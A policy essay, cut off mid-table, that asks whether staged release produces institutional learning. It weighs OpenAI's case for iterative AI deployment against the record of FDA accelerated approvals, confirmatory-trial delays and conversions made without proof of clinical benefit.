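# Does staged release produce institutional learning about risky technology? The drug-approval record and AI deployment

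## The claim for staged release and how accelerated approval works

Staged release means making a product available in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, with the option to stop between steps. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) call their form of it iterative deployment. They release successive models early and expect developers and society to learn from the use of each one. Medicine has a similar, older arrangement. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease on partial evidence, provided that the manufacturer keeps studying the drug and the agency can withdraw the approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021.

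That record is relevant to the AI companies' promise because the conditions for learning were unusually good. A drug company has to answer a narrow question (does this drug help these patients?), and the regulator has legal power to demand the answer and act on it. If institutions learned poorly even under these conditions, AI companies need more than a statement of good intentions to support their looser promise to learn from release. Institutional learning here means that a finding after release changes a decision, a rule or a practice, and not only what someone knows.

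### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states the AI claim plainly in its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of human abilities, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to practice for the jump is to treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for first holding back its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by using what they "learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

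This argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the developer learns, because real use exposes threats and those findings guide the next round of safety research and safeguards. The second is that outside institutions learn, because OpenAI pledges to work in public so that policymakers and other practitioners can learn from its experience. The third is that society adapts, because people encounter systems that improve in small steps and have time to adjust.

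Any one of these can happen without the others. A developer may find and fix a pattern of misuse without telling anyone, in which case regulators learn nothing from it. People may get used to a product without anyone finding out whether it harms them. Adaptation is the hardest of the claims to check because OpenAI doesn't say how an observer could tell whether it had happened.

Lessons from one model help with the next only to the extent that the two are alike, and OpenAI grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, goes further and questions whether AI progress is continuous, arguing that AI has already had several sudden jumps and that the dangerous future ones are those at which existing safeguards stop working just as capabilities rise. Even so, thezvi supports iterative deployment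 for now, provided developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". That condition favours closed release, where the developer controls the model and can switch it off, over open release, where anyone can download a copy. OpenAI also leaves some room for stopping, since it foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits and says it may test these in controlled settings or restrict them to trusted users.

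According to thezvi, the main effect of releasing ChatGPT was a surge of use, interest and spending on such systems. If so, the release used up some of the time for adaptation that it was meant to provide.

### One imagined cancer drug

Suppose a company gives a pill to 120 patients whose lung cancer has spread and no longer responds to standard treatment, and in 40 of them the tumours shrink and stay small for months. Doctors can see this on scans fairly soon, and they hardly need a comparison group to credit the pill, because such tumours rarely shrink by themselves. Finding out whether the pill helps patients live longer takes more patients, more time and a group that does not get it, because some patients would have lived for two years anyway and some for two months.

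Tumour shrinkage serves here as a surrogate endpoint. In FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for manufacturers, the term covers laboratory values, scans and other measures that experts think predict a benefit to patients without themselves being one. A clinical endpoint is a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Surrogates vary a great deal in quality. Lowering blood pressure has prevented strokes with so many different drugs that FDA accepts it as grounds for regular approval. A fall in temperature after a fever-reducing pill, by contrast, tells a doctor nothing about whether the infection is retreating. Accelerated approval is for the cases in between, where FDA judges an effect on the surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". (An early clinical result can sometimes play the same part.)

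FDA makes that judgement about the pill and approves it for one indication, this cancer in patients whom standard treatment has failed. The company may sell it with a label warning that continued approval may depend on further proof. FDA also imposes a postmarketing requirement, a study the company is legally obliged to carry out. Under the current statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, FDA must set the study's conditions by the day of approval. These may include the study plan, enrolment targets and a completion date.

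The required study is called the confirmatory trial. In the imagined case, investigators randomly assign 600 patients to the pill or to standard chemotherapy, then compare overall survival, which is how long patients live after starting treatment, whatever the cause of death. They will probably recruit people at an earlier stage of the same cancer. *Project Confirm*, FDA's public account of accelerated approvals for cancer, explains that patients who can already get a drug on prescription may not want to risk being assigned to the comparison group. A company can also build both stages into a single trial. It applies for approval based on early tumour scans, then keeps the same patients in the trial until it can compare survival.

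If the patients on the pill live longer and FDA accepts the result, the agency lifts the requirement and the approval becomes a regular one, a step called conversion. If the trial fails to verify a benefit, FDA may withdraw the approval, or the company may ask it to. FDA may also use its faster withdrawal procedure when a company does not pursue the trial diligently, when other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or when the company promotes it misleadingly. The statute permits withdrawal in these cases but does not require it, and it entitles the company to notice, a meeting, an appeal and, if no advisory committee has yet considered the matter, a review by one. Some approvals remain in place after a trial fails. People in the field call these approvals "dangling", and FDA defends keeping certain ones where patients have few alternatives, the trial's failure has some explanation,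 and another trial is under way.

### HIV and the rule of 1992

Accelerated approval came out of the HIV epidemic. US law had required proof of effectiveness since 1962, which usually meant long trials that patients with HIV did not have time to wait for. FDA had already approved two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), a rule published that December, turned this practice into a general procedure. The agency noted that in those two cases the studies of clinical benefit were nearly complete at approval, a public research institute was overseeing them, and the manufacturers had agreed beforehand to quick withdrawal if the benefit did not appear. Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997 and,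 at the end of 2022, strengthened the duties attached to it.

Much of what could go wrong was documented before the rule took effect. The trade publisher Pharma Intelligence reported in *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* that Leber, who headed FDA's Neuropharm Division, objected that early access to "promising" drugs is not the same as early access to safe and effective ones. FDA conceded that surrogates had misled doctors before. In the best-known case, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to increase deaths.

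Other commenters worried about the studies themselves. One predicted that manufacturers would have little incentive to finish them after approval, especially if early results looked bad, and asked FDA to set fixed timelines backed by withdrawal or fines. Others expected that patients would refuse the comparison treatment, that results would arrive late, and that there would be political pressure to keep a drug on sale once doctors were used to it. FDA declined to add the penalties. It expected most of the studies to be "already underway at the time of approval", thought companies would be reasonably keen to settle the question, and considered its power to withdraw a drug for lack of diligence a sufficient sanction. It also insisted that acceptance by doctors would be no reason to leave an ineffective drug on the market.

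### Five steps, and how to fake them

The commenters identified different points where learning can break down. There are five steps between a release and a change in the institution, and each can be done in name only yet look genuine unless examined closely.

1. Somebody fixes a question and a deadline before release. For the pill, the question is whether these patients live longer, and there is a date by which the company must report. A promise to keep monitoring is the nominal version, because no result could ever count as a failure and no day ever comes on which the answer is late. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment commits the company to no particular question or date; for hard trade-offs it points to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework.

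2. Somebody finishes the study. Trials can exist on paper for years while a few hospitals recruit a few patients. FDA tries to guard against this in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), also a draft. To count as underway, a trial must have begun enrolling patients and must have a credible completion date and enough progress to make that date believable. Patients in a preliminary dosing phase generally do not count.

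3. The answer bears on the question. A company could finish a trial on time and merely show again that tumours shrink. In 1992 FDA ruled this out: the later study had to show clinical benefit and not just the same effect on the surrogate. The current draft guidance is looser, and in some cases lets a longer look at the same surrogate suffice. That can be sound. In HIV treatment, 24 weeks of suppressed virus supported accelerated approval and 48 weeks supported conversion, since longer suppression was more convincingly tied to lasting benefit. It can also leave the original doubt where it was.

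4. A decision follows. Withdrawal is one such decision and conversion is another. Keeping a drug after a failed trial can be a third, if officials weighed the result and could have gone the other way. (A trial that finds no benefit does not prove there is none, as FDA itself pointed out in 1992.) When a result arrives, goes into a file and alters nothing, the step is nominal.

5. A rule or a practice changes, so that the next product gets different treatment. HIV again supplies a real instance. Evidence built up that the amount of virus in the blood predicts how patients fare, FDA came to treat it as a validated surrogate, and new HIV drugs can now win regular approval on a short-term effect. A published list of lessons that binds nobody would be the nominal version. Draft guidance is a borderline case: according to Clinical Leader (2026), FDA had still not made its 2024 document final that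 May, although the statute behind it was already binding.

Each step depends on the one before, so small failure rates compound. As a hypothetical example, if every step succeeded four times in five, all five would succeed only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A high success rate at any single step, such as completing trials, is therefore weak evidence that the whole chain works. Ordinary use can also reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about, and these can lead straight to a decision without a question or deadline set beforehand.

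### What only release can teach

Those unexpected harms are among the things people can learn only from general use, partly because rare reactions seldom appear in small trials. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 300 patients has about a 3 percent chance of including even one case, and it takes some 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95 percent. Few companies run trials of that size. Other findings need release because they concern how people behave, such as how doctors prescribe outside the approved indication or what people with bad intentions do with an AI model once they have it.

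A confirmatory trial mostly does not need the drug to be on sale. Investigators can give an unapproved drug to volunteers and compare survival, as they did in the first trial of the imagined pill. Sale to the public gets in the way. FDA warns that randomised trials may be hard to conduct if they are not underway when the drug is approved, and where it expects particular trouble it may require companies to finish enrolment before approval. Its example of a trial that cannot start in time is one that depends on an infectious disease outbreak that has not yet occurred, and there the investigators are waiting for the outbreak, not for the drug to go on sale.

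The best reply to this is that early sales may pay for a small company's confirmatory trial, so that release indirectly produces knowledge. Kaltenboeck and colleagues observe that accelerated approval now lets small biotechnology companies earn revenue sooner, and supports treatments that might otherwise go undeveloped because studying them is too costly or complicated. But this works only if somebody makes the company spend the money on the trial, and the commenter of 1992 had already seen why it might prefer not to.

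Early approval reliably gave patients faster access to drugs. The FDA estimates that patients got life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner than they otherwise would have. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. These gains are large, and access was the declared purpose of the 1992 rule, but earlier access is not the same as learning more about the drugs, and it may have made that learning harder. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), the lawyer William Schultz described the worry that if drugs reach the market too early, patients will not join trials, nobody will ever learn whether the drugs work, and later patients will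 be worse off as a result.

OpenAI also defends iterative deployment both as a way to learn and as a way to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. A developer can defend a release on grounds of access alone, but if it cites learning, it should explain what general use would show that controlled tests, or a trial with a few thousand trusted users, would not.

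## How often the required studies were finished, and how late

Finishing the study is the easiest of the five steps to check, because FDA sets deadlines in its approval letters and publishes a list of the studies still open. Companies eventually finish most confirmatory trials. But for drugs approved since 2012, about half of the trials that had finished or fallen due by late 2021 were late, and the drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. Published figures vary widely, mostly because analysts use different denominators, so defenders and critics of accelerated approval can each find one to quote.

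### Converted, withdrawn or still open

Between June 1992 and December 2024, the FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals, counting each drug-indication pair separately. According to *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, 189 of these (55 percent) had converted to regular approval, 45 (13 percent) had been withdrawn, and 110 (32 percent) were still open.

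The 13 percent counts 45 withdrawals against all 344 approvals, including 110 that are still open. Among the 234 that have reached an outcome, 19 percent were withdrawn. The eventual rate could be anywhere from 13 percent, if every open approval converts, to 45 percent (155 of 344), if every one is withdrawn. Nineteen percent is the right forecast only if the open approvals turn out like the resolved ones. They may do slightly worse, because withdrawals tend to take longer than conversions, so at any given date the approvals that will fail are a little more likely to still be open. But most of the open approvals are recent. FDA granted 87 of the 110 within the last five years of the count and the other 23 earlier.

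*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 cancer indications approved from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61 percent) had converted, 31 (19 percent) had been withdrawn and 34 (20 percent) remained open. These shares don't show that cancer drugs both succeed and fail more often than others, because the cohort stops at 2022 and every approval in it had at least a year and a half to reach an outcome. The same paper also lists 200 cancer approvals up to August 2024, with 105 conversions and the same 31 withdrawals. Using this larger total lowers the share withdrawn from 19 to about 16 percent.

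Older approvals mostly avoid this problem because they have had time to reach an outcome. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen and defend the program, sorted approvals by decade in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022). Of the 111 approvals granted before 2012, 88 had converted by the end of 2021, 18 had ended in withdrawal and only 5 were still open, so about 95 percent of approvals at least ten years old had reached an outcome. Of the approvals granted from 2012 to 2021, 102 were still open.

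Both this analysis and the one by Friends of Cancer Research report that conversions have become faster. In the Amgen count, the median time was about four years for approvals from each of the first two decades and 2.3 years for those from the third. Part of that improvement is only apparent, because recent approvals that are slow to convert are left out of the median until they do. An approval from 2019, for example, can appear among the conversions of 2021 only if it converted within about two years. Beakes-Read and colleagues acknowledge that their figure will change as more of the recent approvals convert.

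*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) counts the confirmatory trials for drugs outside cancer. It covers 57 indications approved between June 1992 and May 2018, for which FDA had required 86 trials. By January 2022 companies had fulfilled 69 of those requirements, or 80 percent. The median time from approval to the end of a trial was 39 months, and the median time to regular approval was 53 months. HIV drugs accounted for 23 of the 57 indications, and HIV had an unusually trustworthy surrogate, so the sample may be more favorable than its range of diseases suggests. Companies had published results for 56 of the 86 trials. FDA can act on unpublished results, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug will have trouble finding them.

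An approval can also be withdrawn or converted before its confirmatory trials are finished. Nine of the 31 cancer withdrawals counted by Tibau and colleagues happened because confirmatory data were missing, not because a trial had failed. FDA also converts some approvals while trials are still running. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, which covers drugs approved from 2012 to 2017, traced 34 registered confirmatory trials for 21 drugs that had already converted. Sixteen of those trials were still active or recruiting through 2020. One good trial may be enough for FDA, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it means the number of conversions can't be used to work out how many trials were finished.

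### Why the lateness figures disagree

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that more than half of the trials were late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, put the share at about a third. The FDA's annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 70 percent of open requirements as on schedule. Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed 86 percent of their trials, according to *Study*, a trade news article (Al-Faruque, 2026). *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, a 2026 conference abstract by Dardouri and DiStefano, identified only 24 overdue requirements in the whole accelerated approval program.

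All of these can be true together, because they count different things.

| Source | What was counted | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Required trials for accelerated approvals of 2012–2021, if finished or due | September 2021 | 54 of 100 late |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | Accelerated approvals of 1992–2021 with unfinished trials | May 2022 | 35 of 104 past an original completion date |
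| FDA | Every open postmarketing requirement, whatever its purpose | September 2024 | 1,147 of 1,636 on schedule |
| Al-Faruque, on Siebert and colleagues | Postmarketing trials of several kinds, for drugs approved 2016–2023 | End of 2023 | 76 of 88 completed |
| Dardouri and DiStefano | Accelerated-approval requirements past their original due date | January 2026 | 24 overdue |

The data in the first row show how the choice of denominator changes the share of trials counted as late. Deshmukh and colleagues started with 177 required trials. By their cut-off date, 100 were either finished or due, and the other 77 were unfinished but not yet due. The 54 late trials were 54% of those 100, but 31% of all 177. Of the late trials, 27 had finished (typically a year after the deadline), 3 had ended with the company withdrawing the indication, and 24 were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years overdue.

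Applied to these trials, the Inspector General's method counts only the 101 that are unfinished. Of those, 24 are overdue and 77 are not, so the late share is 24 percent. Dividing all 54 late trials by all 177 requirements, due or not, gives 31 percent. The late share for the same trials on the same day can therefore be 54, 31 or 24 percent, depending on the method. The Inspector General's method misses every trial that finished late, because a trial completed three years after its deadline drops out of the count on the day it is completed.

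The first figure is the most useful for judging whether companies keep their promise, because it measures whether they had delivered by the deadline. It makes companies look slightly better than they were, since it includes trials that finished early but leaves out unfinished trials with equally distant deadlines. But a requirement seems to have counted as met only when FDA declared it so, and some of the lateness may therefore be time the agency spent reading the results.

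In the same study, 15 of 16 trials outside cancer were late, compared with 39 of 84 for cancer. Omae and colleagues found that companies eventually fulfilled 80 percent of non-cancer requirements. Both findings can be right, because a late trial can still finish and the two studies cover different years. We also can't learn much about the rest of medicine from 16 trials, especially when 13 of the 15 late ones concerned blood diseases.

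Some trials were also far later than average. The HHS Office of Inspector General found four approvals with trials between five and nearly twelve years past their original completion dates. It estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may well have worked, but the insurers were paying without knowing which ones did.

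FDA's figure of 70 percent on schedule is the one most likely to mislead, although the agency explains its categories clearly. It counts a requirement as on schedule if it is "pending", meaning that nobody has enrolled a patient and the planned start date has not arrived. Of the 1,147 requirements on schedule in September 2024, 616 were pending. Without those, 531 of the remaining 1,020 requirements were on schedule, or 52 percent.

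The share of studies on schedule can rise even when no company finishes one. Suppose companies are late with 50 of 100 open studies. FDA then approves a batch of new drugs and requires 50 more studies, none of which is due to start for a year. The share on schedule rises from 50 to 67 percent. FDA warns against comparing one year's figure with the next because the set of open requirements keeps changing.

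Most of these requirements are unrelated to accelerated approval and are mainly safety studies and studies in children. Only 113 of the 1,636 were confirmatory requirements for accelerated approvals. Companies were on schedule with 94 of those (83 percent, or 77 percent without the pending ones), which is noticeably better than for the rest. But these figures cover only requirements that were still open, so they miss studies that finished late, as the Inspector General's figures do.

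FDA generally judges a study by its original schedule, but when it extends the deadline for a required study in children, it treats the new date as the original one. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* reports that, of 222 such studies due by the end of 2024 under an original or extended deadline, companies had completed 55 percent, but only 24 percent by the original date. Half had received at least one extension. In the Amgen count, Beakes-Read and colleagues similarly describe 22 of 30 long-open accelerated approvals as "on-time", but 12 of the 22 were on time only by revised dates.

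FDA's report also allows a fairer test, which is to follow all the requirements set in one year. In fiscal 2018 the agency set 316 requirements of all kinds. By September 2024 companies had fulfilled 35 percent of them and were behind schedule on 24 percent. FDA had released companies from another 20 percent, which closes a requirement without an answer. It does this when a study is no longer feasible, would no longer produce useful information, or concerns a drug whose application the company has formally withdrawn. In fiscal 2024 FDA closed 237 requirements, 81 of which the companies had not met. It replaced 19 of those 81 with revised requirements.

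FDA's own information on these studies is somewhat delayed and incomplete. Companies owed the agency 750 annual progress reports in fiscal 2024 and failed to send 101 of them that year. FDA announced the annual figures in April 2026, almost nineteen months after the date they describe. In September 2026, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, by the journalist Hilzenrath (2026), still reported hundreds of studies behind schedule.

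The 86 percent from Siebert and colleagues is the share of trials that companies completed, whether on time or late. It covers only 88 trials for drugs approved over eight years, whereas FDA has lately set about 300 requirements a year. The researchers must have counted a much narrower set of studies, so their figure can't represent the whole system. Within that set, companies did fairly well. Al-Faruque reports that they had published results for 67 of the 76 completed trials by the end of 2025.

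Accelerated approval also shows signs of improvement. The 24 requirements that Dardouri and DiStefano found overdue in January 2026 were a median of 4.6 months late, and 7 were more than a year late. In September 2021, the 24 late trials that were still unfinished were a median of 1.8 years overdue. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined an unfinished requirement differently, and both measured delays that were still growing. But the difference is large, and it is consistent with the good results for accelerated approvals in FDA's report.

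Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many Americans would qualify for each of these drugs, whether or not they have taken it. The estimates range from about 334 people, for a cell therapy against a rare soft-tissue cancer, to about 36,500, for the lung cancer drug adagrasib. They are a fair measure of how many patients the missing study results could affect.

### Deadlines and the search for patients

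A trial can finish on time simply because its deadline was distant. FDA allowed nine years for the required trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug approved in 2021. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, a 2026 study, examined cancer drugs that FDA had approved based on trials without a comparison group.

The agency had allowed more than five years for 34 percent of the confirmatory trials. According to the same study, Chinese regulators allowed that long for only 3 percent, although most of their review documents give no definite deadline.

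Whether such deadlines are too generous depends on how the length of a trial is measured. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined approvals from 2009 to 2018 and found a median deadline of 50 months after approval. The trials needed to follow patients for a median of only 17 months, but the median trial took 44 months from start to completion, according to dates in the public trial registry. The deadlines therefore look very slack only by the first measure. Much of the difference is probably the time it takes to find patients, since a trial that follows each person for 17 months can't finish until about 17 months after the last one joins.

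Finding patients is harder once the drug is on sale, because people who can get it on prescription have little reason to risk being put in the comparison group. The confirmatory trial for the imagined lung cancer pill needs 600 patients. Suppose 50 suitable patients hear about it each month. If 30 of them agree to join, the trial fills in 20 months, but if only 8 agree, it takes more than six years.

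The investigators can wait, look for patients in countries where the pill is not yet on sale, or study people at an earlier stage of the disease. Waiting prolongs the uncertainty. Studying other patients may save time, but the results apply less directly to the people for whom FDA approved the drug.

FDA gives trouble enrolling patients in a trial of a marketed drug as an example of why schedules slip. Friends of Cancer Research considers this problem worst for rare diseases outside cancer, where there are few patients to begin with. Of the five dangling approvals in the Amgen count, three were due to either poor enrolment or a change in treatment that had made the trial unworkable. None of these sources shows how much of the total delay comes from recruitment, and Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for the delays they counted.

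Trials also run late for other reasons. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* reports that the Inspector General cited advances in standard care and the ownership of drug applications. Better standard care can make a trial's comparison treatment obsolete halfway through. Of the 12 approvals with revised dates in the Amgen count, three were delayed by the pandemic and two by a wait for another study. In four more, all in cancer, patients' disease was worsening more slowly than expected. Such trials can't produce results until a set number of patients have got worse, so the delay may have been good news for the patients. A late trial doesn't prove that a company stalled, but Deshmukh and colleagues point out that companies faced few consequences when they did.

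### Starting the trial before approval

If sales make recruitment harder, the obvious remedy is to recruit before sales begin. FDA has had explicit power to require this since the end of 2022 (FDA, *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*). The evidence that early recruitment helps is encouraging but weaker than it looks.

Among the 31 cancer indications that ended in withdrawal, Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years on the market where the confirmatory trial had begun before approval, and 7.3 years where it had not. If starting early caused that difference, it would spare patients years of taking a drug that doesn't help them. However, only about a dozen of the withdrawn indications lacked a running trial at approval, and their times varied greatly (the middle half ran from 2.7 to 9.8 years). Also, a company with money, experience and a common cancer to study can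 start a trial early, and would probably finish sooner anyway. In the Amgen count, withdrawals took around ten years for approvals granted before 2012 and 3.5 years for later ones, so if early starts were rarer before 2012, approval date alone could explain some of the gap.

Indications with a trial already running were also less likely to end in withdrawal, but this association lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. It probably arises because companies start trials early for the drugs they trust, since an early start is unlikely to make a drug work better.

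A separate study by an overlapping team, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), compared how quickly 102 cancer indications had converted to full approval. The median time to conversion was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at initial approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Including withdrawn indications barely changed the gap (3.0 against 6.0 years).

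Some of this time saving comes from starting trials earlier. Completion time is measured from approval, so a trial that is already a year old at approval will finish a year sooner by that measure even if it runs no faster. The earlier start still helps patients because it shortens the time during which they take an unverified drug. But if FDA holds back an approval until the trial has begun, some patients also wait longer for the drug, and part of the time saved after approval is added before it.

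Three other factors were associated with faster conversion. Drugs given priority review, FDA's faster track for applications, converted in a median of 2.9 years, against 5.1 for the rest. Drugs without a boxed warning, the most serious safety warning on a US label, took 2.9 years against 4.6. Drugs whose first trials scored at least moderately on a European scale of clinical benefit took 2.4 years against 3.8. Neither the size of the first trial nor the use of a randomised comparison group made a clear difference. The researchers tested these factors one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, so the factors may overlap and some of the differences may be due to chance.

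Conversion was also faster when the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, taking a median of 2.2 years, against 3.7 when it did not. There are at least two plausible reasons. A large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients, and a company that expects good results has a strong reason to hurry. The data can't distinguish between them, but under either one a long delay is weak evidence against the drug. Tibau and colleagues advise patients and cancer doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign. By that reasoning, the 23 approvals still open after more than five years deserve more suspicion than the 87 younger ones.

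## Whether the finished studies showed what mattered to patients

A company can finish its confirmatory trial on time and still leave patients not knowing whether the drug helps them. Of 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval by mid-2023, but trials had shown a gain in survival or quality of life for only 20 (43 percent) (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*). FDA had converted nine of the 29 without either kind of evidence, and whether that was a mistake has long been disputed.

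A finished trial can leave open whether patients live longer. The company with the imagined lung cancer pill might run a second trial that measures progression-free survival, how long patients live without their cancer growing or spreading. This measure is more informative than tumor shrinkage, but Tibau and colleagues, in their study of conversion times, cite growing evidence that it doesn't reliably track overall survival in most settings.

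The company might instead keep following the original 120 patients and report how long their tumours stayed small. Without a control group, such a report couldn't show whether the pill lengthened their lives. Or the company might run a reliable randomised survival trial in newly diagnosed patients, but patients whose standard treatment had already failed wouldn't know whether the result applied to them.

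*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* traced the evidence behind 69 US conversions to regular approval for cancer drugs first approved without a control group. The evidence was a randomised trial in 54 cases, the complete data from the original trial in 11, and a new trial without a control group in 4. The patient group also often changed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff compared the early and regular approvals for 48 conversions and found a different indication in 30. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, which describes the same study, 38 percent of the 48 had moved to an earlier stage of treatment and 17 percent had become broader in some other way.

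### What the trials measured

*Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits* (Hayes, 2024), a news report for the regulatory affairs society RAPS, breaks down the 29 conversions. The other 17 indications bring the total to 46.

| Status by mid-2023 | Indications |
|---|---|
| Converted, gain in both survival and quality of life | 7 |
| Converted, gain in survival only | 7 |
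| Converted, gain in quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted, neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still awaiting an outcome | 7 |

The table doesn't support the many news stories reporting that about half of these drugs had turned out not to work. The paper's figure of 41 percent without a demonstrated benefit (19 of 46) combines two very different outcomes, ten withdrawals and nine unsupported conversions. The withdrawals ended an approval, as is supposed to happen under the program when a benefit doesn't appear. In the nine unsupported conversions, FDA declared the question settled although patients still lacked the answer they would probably have wanted. Those nine make up almost a third of all conversions.

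Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff also examined all 48 conversions among cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. FDA relied on overall survival in 19 and on progression-free survival in 21. In seven it relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, with or without data on how long the shrinkage lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Hayes reports no conversions based on response rate among 28 from 2013 to 2020, and seven among 19 from 2021 to 2023. Seven is a small number, and it may partly reflect which cancers came up, but response rate is usually the measure that justified the early approval.

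The evidence on quality of life is weaker than these tables suggest, because investigators often didn't report it. Of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' study of conversion times, only 35 had quality-of-life results at conversion, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Readers of the other 67 published trials couldn't tell whether patients felt better, worse or the same.

The pattern is similar outside cancer, though the numbers are smaller. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study by Liu and three colleagues of 50 products for 26 diseases, all given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. Twelve were vaccines, 11 were drugs for neurological diseases and 10 were for non-malignant blood diseases. FDA had converted 19 of the 50 to full approval, 10 based on surrogate measures and 9 based on clinical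 outcomes. For 7 of the 19, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the trial behind the early approval.

A study that repeats an earlier endpoint can still be informative. Some of the seven may have used a clinical outcome both times, since about a third of the trials behind the early approvals had one as a primary measure. Tracking a good surrogate for longer can also add information, as it did with HIV treatment, but outside cancer few surrogates have strong support. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* reports that Ross and colleagues checked 37 markers from FDA's list of surrogates for diseases other than cancer. For most of them, they found no high-strength evidence in published pooled analyses of a link to how patients fare.

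Conversion matters because FDA then loses most of its hold on the company. Cliff, the senior author of the 2024 study, said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that after conversion the agency finds it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. Liu told Craven in *Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (2025) that a company has little reason to volunteer to run a trial that might turn out badly.

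FDA seems to require little further evidence of effectiveness once a drug has regular approval, judging from drugs that never had accelerated approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, looked at drugs with FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which it gives when early results suggest a large improvement on existing treatment. Of 105 such indications with regular approval from the start, 61 were approved on surrogates alone, and FDA required a later study of effectiveness for only 4 of those. It required one for all 52 breakthrough indications with accelerated approval. Some of the 61 needed no such study because their surrogates, such as viral suppression, were already well tested. But for 22 of the 61, the surrogate wasn't on FDA's list of surrogates for that disease.

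So the same measurement can count as provisional evidence for one drug and full proof for another. Zhu, Zhong and Huang found in *Cancer Drugs Approved Based on Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) that 98 of 249 US cancer indications approved on response rate had received regular approval outright. Approvals on response rate are becoming more common, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, which covers a 2026 study of 385 cancer drug approvals.

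### Easy requirements and punctual trials

What a confirmatory trial can show depends heavily on the postmarketing requirement FDA writes in its approval letter. *Specificity of Food and Drug Administration postmarketing requirements* (Lynch, Kurian and colleagues, 2025) records which trial features FDA specified in each of 181 such requirements, covering 161 cancer indications approved between January 2011 and July 2023.

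| Feature of the trial | Share of requirements specifying it |
|---|---|
| Patients to be studied | 98% |
| Endpoints | 81% |
| Randomisation | 63% |
| Comparison treatment | 54% |
| A particular trial or protocol | 45% |
| Length of follow-up | 30% |
| Number of patients to enrol | 26% |
| More than one trial centre | 24% |
| Double-blinding | 13% |
| Diversity of the patients enrolled | 8% |

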